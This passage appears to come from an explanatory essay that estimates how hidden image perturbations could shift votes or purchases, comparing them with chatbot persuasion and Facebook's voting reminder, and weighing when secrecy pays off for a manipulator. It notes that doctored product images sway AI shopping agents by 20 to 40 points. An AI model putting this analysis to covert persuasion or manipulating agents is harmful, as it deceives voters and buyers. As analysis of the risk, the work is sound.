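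The result for feeds depends mostly on how changes in opinion translate into votes. The figure for Facebook's voting reminder is better supported because it rests on records of who voted. The researchers estimated that the reminder directly produced 60,000 votes among about 60 million people, or 1,000 per million. Applying the measured difference of 0.39 percentage points to everyone would give 3,900 per million. The reminder added votes for all parties rather than switching votes between them, so it would favour one side only if the platform targeted it.

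The central estimate for the portrait is 4 votes, compared with 33 and 125 for the other two routes. The ranges overlap, so the portrait's effect may not be the smallest. But the portrait estimate is based on judgements about omelettes, while the chatbot and feed estimates are based on measured changes in political opinion.

### When a weak effect adds up

Veerabadran and colleagues' argument from scale holds if the influence is real, pushes people in the same direction and lasts until they choose.

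Direction matters a great deal. If each of a million voters becomes 2 percentage points more likely to choose the same candidate, that candidate gains 20,000 votes. Now suppose that each voter gets an equally strong push in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, and the typical net result is

0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20 votes

With 100 million voters, pushing everyone in the same direction yields 2 million votes, while pushing each person in a random direction yields about 200. If 55 per cent of people are pushed towards the candidate and 45 per cent away, a tenth of the full effect remains, or 2,000 votes per million voters.

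The evidence on cat-likeness suggests that people's judgements shift in the same direction, since the average answer leaned the predicted way for every target category, although some categories worked better than others. Trust in a politician may be different, because a sterner face could reassure some voters and put others off. Some of the patterns tested by Marczak-Czajka's team similarly seemed to excite some people and calm others. An average from a mixed sample would show the net effect, but a campaign would need to test its own audience to know which way that audience would shift.

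An opponent who uses the same technique can also cancel the gain, and a large audience can't make up for forgetting.

Facebook's election-day reminder is the best example of a weak effect that added up. It encouraged everyone to do the same thing when they could act on it at once. The week-long experiment on emotional posts is only a partial example. It found a very small average shift in a consistent direction, but it measured words in posts rather than a later decision.

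Showing a picture to 100 million people multiplies the effect of a visible smile in the same way as the effect of a perturbation, so scale is not a special advantage of perturbations either. Automation gives perturbations an advantage over human canvassers, who can hold only a limited number of conversations, but chatbots and ranking programs are also automated.

### Where a small, brief bias would matter most

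The sum changes most when people choose while looking at the picture, because memory then drops out. Online shopping fits this description well. Suppose a million shoppers each choose between two similar products, and a perturbation makes one of them look slightly better. They look closely, so delivery can be 0.8. Evaluation stays at the central 0.2, and a quarter of the bias survives the influence of price and reviews:

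1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 800 purchases

If the two products would otherwise sell equally well, this raises sales of the altered one by 0.16 per cent. A large seller might value that, since it gains the same whichever buyers change their minds. But the visible edits tested by Cherep and colleagues gave a 24-point advantage before any allowance for delivery, price and reviews. With the same allowances, they would switch 48,000 purchases, 60 times as many. Some of that advantage came from false information, so a seller bound by rules on honest pictures could not get all of it.

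Recruiters who skim applicants' photographs and travellers who compare hotels are exposed for the same reason. Elections come closest to this where the ballot paper shows the candidates' photographs, as in Ireland, because voters see the faces as they choose. However, printing could easily destroy a change of two brightness levels.

A buyer who lets an AI agent choose from pictures may be more exposed to hidden changes than one who looks at the pictures, because perturbations affect neural networks much more than people. Cherep's team did not test perturbations, but found that even plain, visible edits made AI models more likely to choose a picture, by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. The team warns that whoever controls the pictures in a marketplace could gain an advantage without improving the product. A perturbation that worked on a shopping agent would change what the buyer received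 without having to influence the buyer.

### What secrecy is worth

A manipulator may accept a weaker method if a stronger one would provoke resistance. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had three rounds to talk people out of an economic misconception and into the view that academic economists share. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. Viewers have no such reason to discount a picture if they don't recognise it as an attempt to persuade them.

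Secrecy is most useful to those who can't campaign openly, such as a foreign government or a platform that promises neutrality. They may compare a hidden method with doing nothing, so even gaining a few votes could seem worthwhile.

The risk of exposure limits this appeal. If a method gains G votes when it stays hidden and loses L votes when someone exposes it, it is worth using only if the chance of exposure is below

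G / (G + L)

Suppose a scandal would lose the campaign 1,000 votes per million. With the central gain of 4 votes, the chance of exposure would have to be below 0.4 per cent for the campaign to expect a net gain, which is hard to guarantee when every viewer receives a copy of the evidence. With the optimistic gain of about 1,300 votes, the campaign could accept a risk of more than 50 per cent. The temptation therefore depends on whether the manipulator believes the optimistic figures, as someone who has read only about the 2-point effect might.

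A chatbot with a concealed sponsor is likely to be more effective than a perturbation if a manipulator needs to hide only who is behind the message. Perturbations make more sense if the manipulator must hide that anyone is being persuaded at all.
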